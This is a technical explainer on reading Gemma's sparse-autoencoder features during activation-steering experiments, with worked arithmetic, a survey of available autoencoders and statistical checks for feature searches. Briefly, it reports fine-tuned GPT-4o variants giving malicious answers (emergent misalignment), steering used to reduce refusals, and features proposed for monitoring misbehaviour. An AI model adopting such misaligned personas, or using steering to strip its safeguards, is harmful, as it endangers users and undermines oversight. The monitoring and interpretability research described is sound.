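# Reading Gemma's internal features with sparse autoencoders during steering experiments

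## What a sparse autoencoder reads and what steering changes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that takes a vector from inside a language model and rewrites it as a short list of active features, many of which people can name. Researchers use SAEs to study models such as Gemma, Google's family of open-weight language models. Steering is a separate technique in which an experimenter adds a chosen vector to the model's internal activations while it runs. This shifts the output, for example toward more flattery or fewer refusals. Researchers can combine the two by steering the model, running the SAE on the resulting activations, and using the named features to try to interpret what the steering did.

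Reading a steered model with an SAE is difficult because the SAE learns from the activations of an unsteered model, and because "what is going on inside" can mean several different vectors. Understanding why this matters requires some knowledge of how a language model carries information as it runs and the arithmetic an SAE performs on that information.

### The residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token from the ones before it. Gemma is a transformer, like almost every current language model. It turns each token into a vector (the embedding), passes these vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the result into probabilities for the next token. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately.

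The layers pass information to one another through a vector at each token position, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. Every layer takes its input from this vector and adds its output back to it, so at any depth the stream is the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. Information in the stream stays there unless a later layer deletes it. Steering can therefore work by simply adding a vector at one layer, because a vector added at layer 12 is still available to layer 13 and the layers above it.

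We have no reason to expect an individual coordinate of the stream, such as coordinate 417, to mean anything in particular. Elhage and colleagues point out that if you rotated the whole stream, and rotated the matrices that connect to it in the same way, the model would behave identically.

Neurons inside the MLP look more promising because the network applies its nonlinear function to each of them separately, but a single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studied one explanation, superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction almost, but not exactly, at right angles to the others. An active feature then makes its near neighbours look slightly active too, but this interference does little harm when most features are absent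 most of the time. In one experiment, a toy network had to fit five features into two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when all five were usually present, but began to pack in extra ones when the researchers made the features rare. These results may not hold for a large model, but if the same thing happens in Gemma, the directions worth finding far outnumber the coordinates and no neuron lines up with them.

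### The autoencoder

An SAE is an attempt to recover those directions. It holds a dictionary of features, from about 16,000 to a million in the SAEs for Gemma, and each entry has two halves: encoder weights that detect the feature and a decoder direction that writes it. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, the current set of SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, give the arithmetic for an activation vector x as

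f(x) = JumpReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

The encoder multiplies x by the matrix W_enc and adds a bias, which yields one score per feature. JumpReLU then sets a score to zero if it falls below that feature's own threshold, θ, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The result is the feature's activation, and the full set of activations for one vector is its readout. To rebuild x, the decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its activation, then adds up the results and another bias to get x̂. The difference between x and x̂ is the reconstruction error. McDougall and colleagues call the dictionary entries "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts the model may use. Most people call both "features", but a dictionary entry may not match any concept in the model.

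Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀

where ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of features that are not zero and λ is the price of each one. Averaged over many tokens, that number is the SAE's L0. The two terms pull against each other, because with a fixed dictionary a better reconstruction usually needs more active features. For their own SAEs, McDougall and colleagues mostly used a variant that penalises the squared distance between the count and a target, which lets them aim for an L0 of, say, 10 or 100.

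The threshold addresses a problem with earlier SAEs, which used the plain ReLU function and so zeroed only negative scores. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that an absent feature's score tends to be low but isn't always negative, so ReLU lets through some false positives. Lowering the bias removes them, but it also reduces every genuine activation by the same amount. The older penalty also shrank activations, because it was based on their sum (the L1 norm) instead of their number. A separate threshold determines whether a feature counts as active without changing the size of its activation. Training the threshold is difficult because a tiny change in it almost never changes the loss for a given example. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore estimated the gradient of the average loss, using scores close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, at equal sparsity,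 the resulting SAEs reconstructed activations better than Gated SAEs and at least as well as TopK SAEs, which keep only the K highest scores.

To work through the calculation on a small example, suppose the stream has three dimensions and the SAE has four features, with all biases zero and every threshold at 0.5. The feature directions are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (−0.6, 0, 0.8), and each is used as both the encoder weights and the decoder direction. Four directions in three dimensions can't all be at right angles to each other, and here feature 4 points partly along feature 3 and partly against feature 1.

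For x = (3, 2, 0.4), the scores are 3, 2, 0.4 and −1.48. Feature 4's score is negative, so it is set to zero. Feature 3's score is positive, so a plain ReLU would keep it, but JumpReLU sets it to zero because it is below the feature's threshold. The readout is (3, 2, 0, 0) and the reconstruction is (3, 2, 0), which leaves an error of (0, 0, 0.4), with a squared length of 0.16. If λ is 0.2, the loss is 0.16 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.56. Keeping feature 3 would remove the error but raise the loss to 0.6. The error therefore arises because the loss favours leaving small components out, not because the autoencoder was poorly trained.

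In practice, an SAE can miss a large part of the activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that used fewer than 300 active features per token and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% was unexplained. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) replaced Gemma 2's original activations with SAE reconstructions, and the model's predictions got worse. Errors in the residual stream hurt predictions more than errors in the output of a single attention or MLP part. The researchers guess that this is because all later layers depend on the stream, whereas one part contributes only a small fraction of it.

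A readout is a list of numbers, and the features are named in a separate step. Hussein, Raval and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the common approach: collect the texts on which a feature is active, show them to a language model, and ask what they have in common. The answer becomes the feature's label. The label is therefore based on what activates the feature, not on what happens when someone adds the feature's decoder direction to the residual stream.

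### Adding a vector

Steering replaces the residual stream vector h at one layer, the injection layer, with

h′ = h + c d

Here d is a direction of length one and c is the steering strength. Steering usually adds the vector c d at many token positions. For instance, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, add it at every position of the prompt and at each token the model generates. The effect of a given strength depends on the length of h. In the same experiments, the average length was 772 for the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and 35 for Llama 3.1 8B, so a strength of 100 would be about 13% of the average length in Gemma and almost three times the average length in Llama.

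The steering vector d usually comes from one of two sources. The first is a mean difference, which is the average activation over prompts that show some behaviour minus the average over prompts that don't. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) used pairs of multiple-choice prompts that were identical except for the answer letter at the end, and recorded the activations at that letter. The subtraction cancels whatever the two prompts share and, with luck, leaves the behaviour.

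The other source is the SAE itself, whose decoder directions can be used as d. An experimenter can use a single feature's direction or a weighted sum of many. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports results on Gemma 2 2B for sets of 100 to 1,500 features. Clamping is a closely related method in which the experimenter fixes a feature's activation at a chosen value.

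In the small example, steering along feature 3 with a strength of 3 also activates feature 4. The vector x becomes (3, 2, 3.4), and the scores become 3, 2, 3.4 and 0.92. Feature 4's direction partly aligns with feature 3's, so steering raises its score, which the large first coordinate of x had kept down. The squared reconstruction error also rises, from 0.16 to about 0.85, because the decoder now adds feature 4 to the reconstruction of a vector that features 1 to 3 alone would have reconstructed perfectly.

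### What goes into the encoder

Somebody who reports having "run the SAE on the steering" might have passed any of three things through the encoder: the steering vector itself, the activations of the steered model, or the activations of an unsteered model as it rereads the text that the steered model wrote. Many later errors come from treating one of these as another. The toy SAE is enough to show that the steering vector and the steered activations give different answers:

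| Vector passed to the encoder | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered activation (3, 2, 0.4) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Steered activation (3, 2, 3.4) | 3 | 2 | 3.4 | 0.92 |
| Steering vector alone (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |

The steering vector by itself seems to be nearly as much about feature 4 as about feature 3, but feature 4 is minor in the steered activation. The encoder is nonlinear, so you can't predict the steered activation's features by adding the steering vector's features to the original ones, and the effect of steering depends on the original activation. Real SAEs, unlike the toy, also have biases tuned to whole activations, and a steering vector isn't one. Mayne and colleagues found that for one steering vector in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, the encoder gave almost the same top features as it gave for a vector of zeros.

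Reading features during steering usually means applying the SAE to the steered model's activations, and the readout's meaning depends on the layer. At the injection layer, much of any change in the readout comes from the encoder detecting the vector that the experimenter added. At later layers, the readout also reflects what the intervening layers computed from the vector, but this is mixed with the vector itself, which is still in the residual stream. A steered activation may also be off-distribution, meaning unlike the activations the SAE was trained on, but the encoder will still return a list of features for it.

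Rereading avoids the added vector. The experimenter saves the text from the steered run, switches the steering off, feeds the text back in as ordinary input and encodes the activations. Any feature active in this second pass is active because of the text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen use this approach to rank features, by passing recorded answers back through the model and the SAE, and to score steered answers, by the probability the unsteered model assigns to each token. Rereading characterises a text without interference from the vector, but it can't show how the steered model produced that text. The same bridge feature may well be active when a model writes about bridges because of an added vector and when it processes a text about bridges, but for different reasons.

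After a few sentences of a long answer, a steered model's activations reflect both the steering vector and the steered text it has already written. Comparing them with the unsteered model's activations on the same text holds the words fixed, so any remaining difference comes from the vector.

### Where the practice came from

In 2023 a team at Anthropic used SAEs to extract interpretable features from a one-layer transformer, but it was unclear whether the method would work on larger models. In May 2024 Templeton and colleagues showed that it did, using SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. To demonstrate the result to the public, Anthropic put *Golden Gate Claude* online for 24 hours, a version of the model with its Golden Gate Bridge feature turned up. It steered most conversations to the bridge, and when asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across and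 paying the toll. Outsiders couldn't repeat the work because Claude's weights were private. Later in 2024 Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. This let anyone with modest hardware run steering experiments with a full set of SAEs.

### Regimes

A readout at every token of every answer is a lot of data, so researchers would like to summarise it, for example by saying that the model has switched to a different persona. This would also make monitoring much easier, if a model has a few distinct ways of operating and the SAE can show which one is active. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had been fine-tuned on bad advice in one narrow field and then gave malicious answers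 to unrelated questions. Out of 2.1 million SAE features, it identified a "toxic persona" feature that was active in all the misaligned models it examined. Steering towards this feature made the original model misbehave, and steering away from it suppressed the misbehaviour in the fine-tuned models. In some cases the feature revealed the problem before sampled answers did, and the paper proposed this kind of check as an early warning.

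People call this a "regime", but the term has no agreed definition. A workable one is a way of operating that holds over a range of prompts or steering strengths and differs from its neighbours in several measures at once. A plausible candidate comes from Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, who steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with a feature whose label concerns the model's disclaimers about being an AI. At a strength of −200, a collective "we" voice replaced the disclaimers, and the text stayed coherent. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering Llama 3.3 70B has little effect at low strengths and makes the output incoherent at high ones. At strengths in between, the model corrects itself despite the steering.

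Several measures are required at once because any one of them can change suddenly without an abrupt change inside the model. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) found "distinct phases" in which a slight change in steering strength, or in the number of examples in the prompt, flips a model's behaviour. They explain this by proposing that steering and examples each add smoothly to the log odds of a behaviour, and that the probability shifts sharply because the curve converting log odds to probability is S-shaped and steep in the middle. The predictions of this simple model correlated at 0.98 with the real probabilities across held-out steering strengths. SAE readouts can also jump. Under JumpReLU, an activation can never lie between zero and its threshold, so a small push that takes a feature just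 past its threshold moves the readout from zero to roughly the threshold value.

*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) provides some evidence against the idea that steering switches a model into a new state that persists without the vector. The experimenters added a vector at the usual layer and subtracted it at a later one, leaving in place everything the layers in between had computed. If the model had already settled into a new state, the effect should have survived. In all fourteen cases, seven in a Qwen model and seven in a Llama model, it disappeared unless the subtraction came late in the network, at around blocks 18 to 25. The effect therefore depended on the vector's presence for most of the model's depth. However, the experiment concerns the passage through the layers and provides little evidence about what builds up over a long answer, where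 the words already written remain in the context after the vector is removed.

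## Choosing the Gemma model, the layer and the autoencoder

A steering experiment requires choosing a model, a layer and an SAE together, because each SAE works on one layer of one model. Gemma 3 has the best SAE coverage. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 for it on 19 December 2025, with SAEs for all five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The release covers both the base version of each size, which Google trained only to predict text, and the chat version, which it trained further to follow instructions and hold conversations.

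### What Gemma Scope 2 contains

Each SAE takes its input from one of three sites in a layer: the output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, or the residual stream after the MLP. For steering, you mostly need the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues trained SAEs for every layer at two widths, 16k and 256k features (some documents write 256k as 262k because the exact number is 262,144), with target L0s of 10 and 100. They provide a larger selection at four depths, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through the model. The widths at these depths are 16k, 64k, 256k and, for the residual stream only, one million, and the target L0s are 10, 50 and 150. In the 4B model, the four depths are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, counting from zero.

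For steering and for finding features connected to behavioural traits, Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends residual-stream SAEs from these four depths, with a width of 262k and a "medium" L0 of 30 to 60. The model card for the 4B chat model, also by McDougall and colleagues, recommends a width of 64k or 256k, again with a medium L0. In their tests on Gemma 3 1B, wider SAEs and higher L0s improved reconstruction and had little effect on interpretability scores. A medium L0 is therefore a compromise between accurate reconstruction and a list of active features short enough to read.

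The highest L0 label covers 90 to 150 in the announcement but 60 to 150 on the model card, so it is safer to take the L0 value from each SAE's `config.json` file. The card's sample code specifies layer 12, which is one of the four depths in the 270M model but not in the 4B model.

The four depths largely determine which layer to choose, because at least one reading should come from above the injection layer. In the 4B model, for example, you could inject at layer 17 and read at layers 17, 22 and 29.

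### Gemma 2 and Gemma 4

Many published steering experiments use Gemma 2, for which the original Gemma Scope has far fewer chat SAEs than Gemma Scope 2 offers for its models. Lieberum and colleagues trained almost all of the original SAEs on base models. The exceptions are a few for the 9B chat model, at layers 9, 20 and 31, which they trained on ordinary documents wrapped in chat formatting. There are none for the 2B chat model, which both Mayne and colleagues and Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen steered. For the chat SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues continued training the base SAEs on real user prompts and the Gemma model's own responses.

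How well a base SAE works on a chat model depends on the measure. Lieberum and colleagues generated 1,024 responses with the 9B chat model and reconstructed the activations with both kinds of SAE. Replacing the activations with either SAE's reconstructions did little harm to the model's predictions, and the base SAE was only slightly worse, but it reconstructed the activations less accurately. The researchers suggest that chat training mostly re-weights existing features and adds some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next token. If so, a base SAE could lack features that matter for studying refusals or personas, and the prediction test would barely show it.

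*BioRefusalAudit* (2026), a hackathon project on how models refuse dangerous biology requests, reported that there was no Gemma Scope for the newer Gemma 4 family in May 2026. The project trained its own SAE for the chat version of the small E2B model. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing SAE features, hosts SAEs by Decode Research for the E4B model, as well as an SAE for layer 30 of the 31B model. *gemma-loupe* covers all 35 layers of E2B with TopK SAEs.

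SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 4 E4B fail badly on the chat version. Tawfeek (2026), in *SAEs for google/gemma-4-E4B-it (layers 7 / 21 / 35)*, ran Decode Research's base SAEs on the chat model and found that the share of variance explained on web text was −1008, −268 and −69 at the three layers. A value of −1008 means that the squared error was about a thousand times the variance of the activations, so predicting the average activation for every token would have been far more accurate. Training the same SAEs on about 25 million more tokens from the chat model raised the share to between 0.81 and 0.87. Successful transfer on Gemma 2 9B therefore does not guarantee success on another Gemma model.

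| Model | Residual-stream SAEs for the base model | For the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Every layer, 16k and 65k; up to 1m at a few layers | None in Gemma Scope |
| Gemma 2 9B | Every layer, 16k and 131k; up to 1m at a few layers | Layers 9, 20 and 31, 16k and 131k |
| Gemma 2 27B | Layers 10, 22 and 34, 131k | None in Gemma Scope |
| Gemma 3, all sizes | Every layer, 16k and 262k; up to 1m at four layers | The same |
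| Gemma 4 E2B | Every layer, 49k (*gemma-loupe*) | One, from *BioRefusalAudit* |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Layers 7, 21 and 35, 65k (Decode Research) | The same layers, 65k (Tawfeek) |

Unless there is a particular reason to use another model, a chat version of Gemma 3 is the obvious choice.

### Measuring the fit

Researchers usually measure how well an SAE fits in two ways. The first is the fraction of variance unexplained:

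FVU = (mean of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (mean of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̄ is the average activation. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction and 1 is no better than always returning the average. Variance explained is 1 − FVU. The second measure is added language-model loss, or delta loss, which is how much worse the model predicts the next token when reconstructions replace its activations. FVU counts every error by its size, whether or not the model uses what is missing. Delta loss counts only errors that affect predictions, and only on the text in the test.

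Average reconstruction error and average added loss can hide large differences between token positions and types of text. Lieberum and colleagues found that the reconstruction error in the residual stream of Gemma 2 9B starts near zero, rises quickly over the first few tokens and then levels off. A test on short prompts will therefore show less error than one on long answers. The added loss was lowest on formulaic mathematics problems. It was highest on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because the training text was mostly English.

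Tawfeek found a more extreme case in Decode Research's SAEs on the base Gemma 4 model. The variance explained was 0.87 to 0.89 in earlier measurements on seven short texts, but 0.19, 0.75 and 0.79 at the three layers on longer passages. In those passages, 0.1% of the tokens accounted for 56% to 88% of the squared error, and without them the variance explained was about 0.90. The activation vectors of these tokens were not unusually long, so filtering out long vectors would not have removed them.

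You can check your setup before steering by running a few thousand tokens of the kind of text you plan to study through the unsteered model and the SAE. The sample should exclude the start-of-text token and chat-format markers, because SAE training generally excludes some or all of these. You can then compute the FVU for the whole sample, look at the error for each token, and compare the average number of active features with the L0 in the configuration file. If the FVU is close to or above 1, you probably have the wrong layer, the wrong version of the model or special tokens in the sample.

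An SAE can reconstruct activations well without finding the right features. McDougall and colleagues note that there is no consensus on a reliable measure of the quality of an SAE or its features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations in 100 dimensions, made from 3,200 known directions with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and L0. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. However, TopK recovered only 43% of the true directions, and JumpReLU, Matryoshka and BatchTopK (which keeps the highest scores across a whole batch of tokens) recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common.

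These percentages probably don't carry over to Gemma, whose features are neither independent nor randomly placed. But the experiment shows that both JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs can explain most of the variance with a largely incorrect dictionary, and Gemma Scope 2 combines JumpReLU with Matryoshka training.

### Splitting and absorption

A wider SAE dictionary adds new features and can also split a feature from a narrower one into several more specialised features, which is called feature splitting. For instance, a 16k SAE might have one flattery feature where a 256k SAE has separate features for praising someone's writing and praising their looks. If steering moved the praise from writing to looks, only the 256k SAE's readout would change.

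You can check for this by repeating the analysis at another width, which Gemma Scope 2 allows at every layer. You can also find the wide SAE's features whose decoder directions have the highest cosine similarity with the narrow feature's direction (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle) and add up their activations. If the sum stays steady while the individual activations rise and fall, activation is shifting among closely related features.

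Feature absorption is harder to notice because a general feature is inactive in specific cases where it still applies. Suppose the first coordinate of a three-dimensional stream stands for "animal" and the second for "dog". A text about a cat gives (1, 0, 0), and a text about a dog gives (1, 1, 0), since dogs are animals. With one feature per coordinate, the dog text needs two active features.

The SAE can represent the dog text with one active feature instead of two by making the dog feature's decoder direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which already includes "animal". The animal feature then gets the encoder weights (1, −1, 0), which give 1 on the cat text and 0 on the dog text. The reconstruction is still perfect, and if each active feature adds 0.2 to the loss, the loss on the dog text falls from 0.4 to 0.2. Every text that activates the animal feature is about an animal, so its label will look right.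 But an inactive animal feature no longer means that the text isn't about an animal.

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* introduced the training method that Gemma Scope 2 uses to reduce absorption. It trains several nested dictionaries at once, and each has to reconstruct the activation using only its own features. If "animal" is in a small inner dictionary and "dog" is only in a larger one, the inner dictionary still has to reconstruct dog texts, so "animal" has to be active on them. On Gemma 2 2B, the method reduced absorption but did not eliminate it, and made chosen concepts easier to detect and erase. The original Gemma Scope does not use this method. For Gemma 2 2B and 9B, *a bunch of matryoshka saes* provides autoencoders that do, at every layer of the residual stream, although their settings were not tuned much.

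A researcher can test a feature for absorption by writing about fifty varied prompts that clearly involve the concept and counting those on which the feature is inactive. The next step is to train a linear probe, a simple classifier on the raw activations, to detect the same concept. Where the probe detects the concept but the feature is inactive, the features most likely to have absorbed it are the other active ones whose decoder directions point partly along the probe's.

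### Different seeds, different features

The features an SAE learns depend partly on the random seed used to set its initial weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with 131,000 features on one MLP in Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that only 30% of the features were shared between seeds. They found the same problem in three language models and several types of SAE, and it was worse with TopK than with the older ReLU type. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to break up activations, not a complete list of the features that the model "truly" uses. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which varies the amount of training data, reaches the related conclusion that SAEs can behave alike without having the same features.

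This instability is less of a problem if the unstable features matter little. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each feature the probability that a similar one appears when the SAE is retrained. Stable features carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Unstable ones had little effect and mostly responded to rare surface forms, such as particular strings. The unstable features also tended to lie within the same subspace across seeds, which suggests that the SAEs divided the same region of activation space differently. A finding about a group of related features may therefore hold across seeds even when a finding about one of them does not.

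This is easy to check at the four main depths in Gemma Scope 2, because McDougall and colleagues trained extra seeds there for one combination of width and L0. You can compare each feature that your conclusion depends on with the closest decoder direction in another seed's SAE. In a stream of 2,560 dimensions, the best match among 65,536 random directions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, so 0.4 is well above chance but too low to count as the same feature. It also helps to check that the two features are active on the same tokens.

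A match between the base and chat SAEs of Gemma Scope 2 is much weaker evidence, because McDougall and colleagues initialised each chat SAE from the corresponding base SAE. The two would resemble each other even if another seed would have produced different features.

### Structure in the reconstruction error

The part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild can include real features as well as noise. Lieberum and colleagues note that narrower SAEs entirely miss some features that wider ones capture, and whatever an SAE misses stays in the error. Some of the error may also come from structure that doesn't fit the form of an SAE at all. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) cites earlier work in which language models represented some quantities along circles or helices. A sum of a few fixed directions is a clumsy way to describe a circle, because each point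 needs a different combination.

In a steering experiment, the behaviour of interest may be partly represented in the SAE's reconstruction error, which the feature readout doesn't show. To test for this, you can collect unsteered activations from texts that show the behaviour and texts that don't, subtract the SAE's reconstruction from each, and train a linear probe on what remains. If the probe can tell the two groups apart on new texts, the error contains information about the behaviour. Steering could then change something relevant inside the model without changing any SAE feature.

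### Random models and random directions

Many features have sensible labels, but these don't by themselves show that the SAE has found something real in the model, though people often take them as evidence of this. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that SAEs on transformers with random weights, which had learned nothing, also produced features that scored well on the usual automated tests. This can happen because text has structure of its own, and a random network still gives different words different vectors. An SAE can therefore find a feature for a particular word or type of word without the network having learned a concept.

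Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with three restricted versions. One had fixed random decoder directions, one had fixed random encoder weights, and the third, called soft-frozen, could adjust its decoder directions but had to keep each one's cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The soft-frozen version came close to ordinary SAEs on every test, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on detecting concepts with a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing a fact without changing others.

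The comparison is less damaging than it looks from those numbers, because the soft-frozen version still has considerable room to learn. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a completely different target, which is very high in a space of 2,304 dimensions. The stricter versions do noticeably worse on some tests. At an L0 of 160, fixing the decoder cut the variance explained by a JumpReLU SAE from 0.85 to 0.58. In BatchTopK SAEs, it lowered the editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6. But the ordinary and fixed-decoder BatchTopK SAEs both scored 0.70 on single-feature detection at an L0 of 225. Korznikov and colleagues think this is partly because, among tens of thousands of features, some will match any given concept by chance.

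That last result matters for steering because an experimenter might search 262,000 features for the one that best separates flattering answers from honest ones. Running the same search on random directions is a control that takes little compute. The experimenter generates as many random directions as the SAE has features, subtracts the average from the activations, projects them onto the directions, and gives each direction a threshold that makes it active as often as the corresponding feature. If the best random direction separates held-out answers about as well as the best feature, the separation is no evidence that the SAE has isolated anything. A fuller test is to train a restricted SAE, which took Korznikov and colleagues about 12 hours per SAE on one A100 GPU.

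### Features that vanish when the prompt gets longer

Each of an SAE's features could pass all these tests and the features could still be hard to interpret as a set. If the readout were a simple list of the concepts present, changing "shovel" to "yellow shovel" should add features for "yellow" and keep those for "shovel". In August 2026, Bolik and colleagues tested this by putting 200 nouns in the sentence "This is a …" and adding up to five compatible adjectives to each noun. They always read the features at the noun, and measured what share of the features active on the bare noun were inactive when adjectives were added. They tested Gemma Scope 2 SAEs for every Gemma 3 size and SAEs for three other language models.

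Typically, 20–60% of the noun's features disappeared. The loss grew with the number of adjectives, but the first adjective had the largest effect, removing about half of the features in deeper layers. Some loss is expected because a feature that responds to a noun directly after "a", for instance, should be inactive once "yellow" comes between them. This may help explain why the first adjective matters most, but features of this kind are unlikely to account for half of the readout.

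The researchers considered two other explanations. The first is that features for "yellow" interfere with those for "shovel" and could push some of them below their thresholds. They simulated this by adding random combinations of SAE decoder directions to the noun's activation, a crude form of steering. In the Gemma models, this removed a comparable share of features in some early and middle layers but did not reproduce the rise in deeper layers. The second explanation is absorption, in which a more specific shovel feature replaces a general one. Bolik and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because Gemma's Matryoshka SAEs lost features at broadly similar rates to ordinary SAEs. But the ordinary SAEs belonged to other language models, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the training method from differences between the models.

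In the 270M model, about 80% of the lost features that had been active at an earlier layer had scores between minus and plus one threshold at the noun, and few had strongly negative scores. The scores before JumpReLU can therefore show whether a feature has narrowly missed its threshold or whether the activation now points away from the feature.

Sets of features also don't seem to capture meaning better than raw activations do. Bolik and colleagues grouped words by how many features they shared and compared the groups with human categories such as "bird", on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. At the best layer of each Gemma 3 model, grouping by shared features scored between 0.27 and 0.47, depending on the SAE, while grouping by raw activations scored between 0.40 and 0.49.

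Steering nearly always changes the wording of an answer, so some features will appear or disappear even if nothing else about the model's behaviour has changed. An experimenter can find out how many by making harmless edits to unsteered prompts, such as adding an adjective or paraphrasing, and measuring the share of features lost at the words that stay the same. This test should use the same SAE and layer as the steering experiment. If adding an adjective removes 40% of the features at a noun, losing 40% in a steered run is not yet evidence of an unusual change.

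## Finding the features to read and checking their labels

A wide Gemma Scope 2 SAE has 262,144 features, and most are irrelevant to any given experiment. Researchers usually find the relevant ones by collecting texts that show a behaviour and texts that don't, then looking for features that are more active in the first group. This search is easy to run, but some of the features it finds will differ between the groups only by chance, and others will respond to a stock phrase that happens to accompany the behaviour.

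### The contrastive search

To study flattery, you first collect flattering and honest answers to the same kinds of request, such as feedback on a poem. The two groups should match in topic, length and format, because the search will pick up any systematic difference between them. You then run the texts through the model, encode the activations at the chosen layer with the autoencoder, and reduce each answer to one number per feature. If the flattering answers came from steered runs, running the texts through the model with steering off keeps the steering vector from affecting the feature ranking.

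To get one number per feature, researchers usually average its activation over the tokens of the answer, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen do. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, take the maximum instead. The choice can reverse the ranking of two features. In a 100-token answer, a feature with an activation of 50 at one token and zero elsewhere has an average of 0.5 and a maximum of 50, while a feature with an activation of 2 at every token scores 2 on both. Compared with averaging, taking the maximum favours features that activate briefly, including features for single words, over features that stay active.

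Next, you rank the features by how much the groups differ. The raw difference between group averages favours features whose activations are large in general. Cohen's d corrects for this by dividing by the pooled standard deviation:

d = (ā₁ − ā₂) / s_pooled

By convention, 0.8 counts as a large effect. You then read the texts that most strongly activate the top features, guess what each feature responds to, and test each guess on prompts you left out of the search.

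A second comparison group can rule out some wrong features early. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen asked three chat models introspective questions such as "what fascinates you?" and found that most answers used a narrow vocabulary. They compared these answers with instructions for cooking and car repair, and with the few introspective answers that avoided the vocabulary. The second comparison lowers the ranking of features that merely respond to introspective questions. But for Gemma 2 2B, only 47 of 2,000 introspective answers avoided the vocabulary, so half of each feature's ranking score depended on those 47 texts.

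### Large differences by chance

Now suppose you have ten flattering and ten honest answers, and none of the 262,144 features has anything to do with flattery. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each feature's score vary between answers according to a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between the two group averages then has a standard error of

√(1/10 + 1/10) ≈ 0.45

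A single feature has a 0.037 probability of reaching a difference of 0.8, or about 1.8 standard errors, by chance. Across the dictionary, about 9,700 features would do so. The largest chance difference would typically be about 4.55 standard errors, or 2.0. If the SAE also had one real flattery feature with a difference of 1.0, about 3,300 meaningless features would rank above it. With 1,000 answers in each group, the largest chance difference would be only about 0.2.

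Real features are usually zero, which changes the probability of a chance match but doesn't remove the problem. Suppose 10,000 features are each active in exactly three of the twenty answers, chosen at random. The probability that all three are flattering is (10 × 9 × 8) / (20 × 19 × 18) ≈ 0.105, so about 1,050 features would seem to respond only to flattery.

A permutation test measures how large a difference the search finds when the labels are random. You shuffle the labels "flattering" and "honest" among the answers, recompute the difference for every feature and record only the largest. After doing this perhaps 1,000 times, you keep the features whose real difference exceeds 95% of the recorded maxima. In the first example, the maxima would cluster around 2, so the genuine feature would fail and you would know you needed more answers. The Bonferroni correction is simpler, since it just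 divides the accepted error rate by the number of features, but it is too strict when many features rise and fall together. Shuffling accounts for this because it keeps each answer's feature values together.

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen ran 200 such shuffles on their Qwen data. The largest difference in raw activation averaged 1.43 with shuffled labels and was 31.55 with the real ones. No shuffle produced a difference as large as the real one, which gives a p-value below 0.005.

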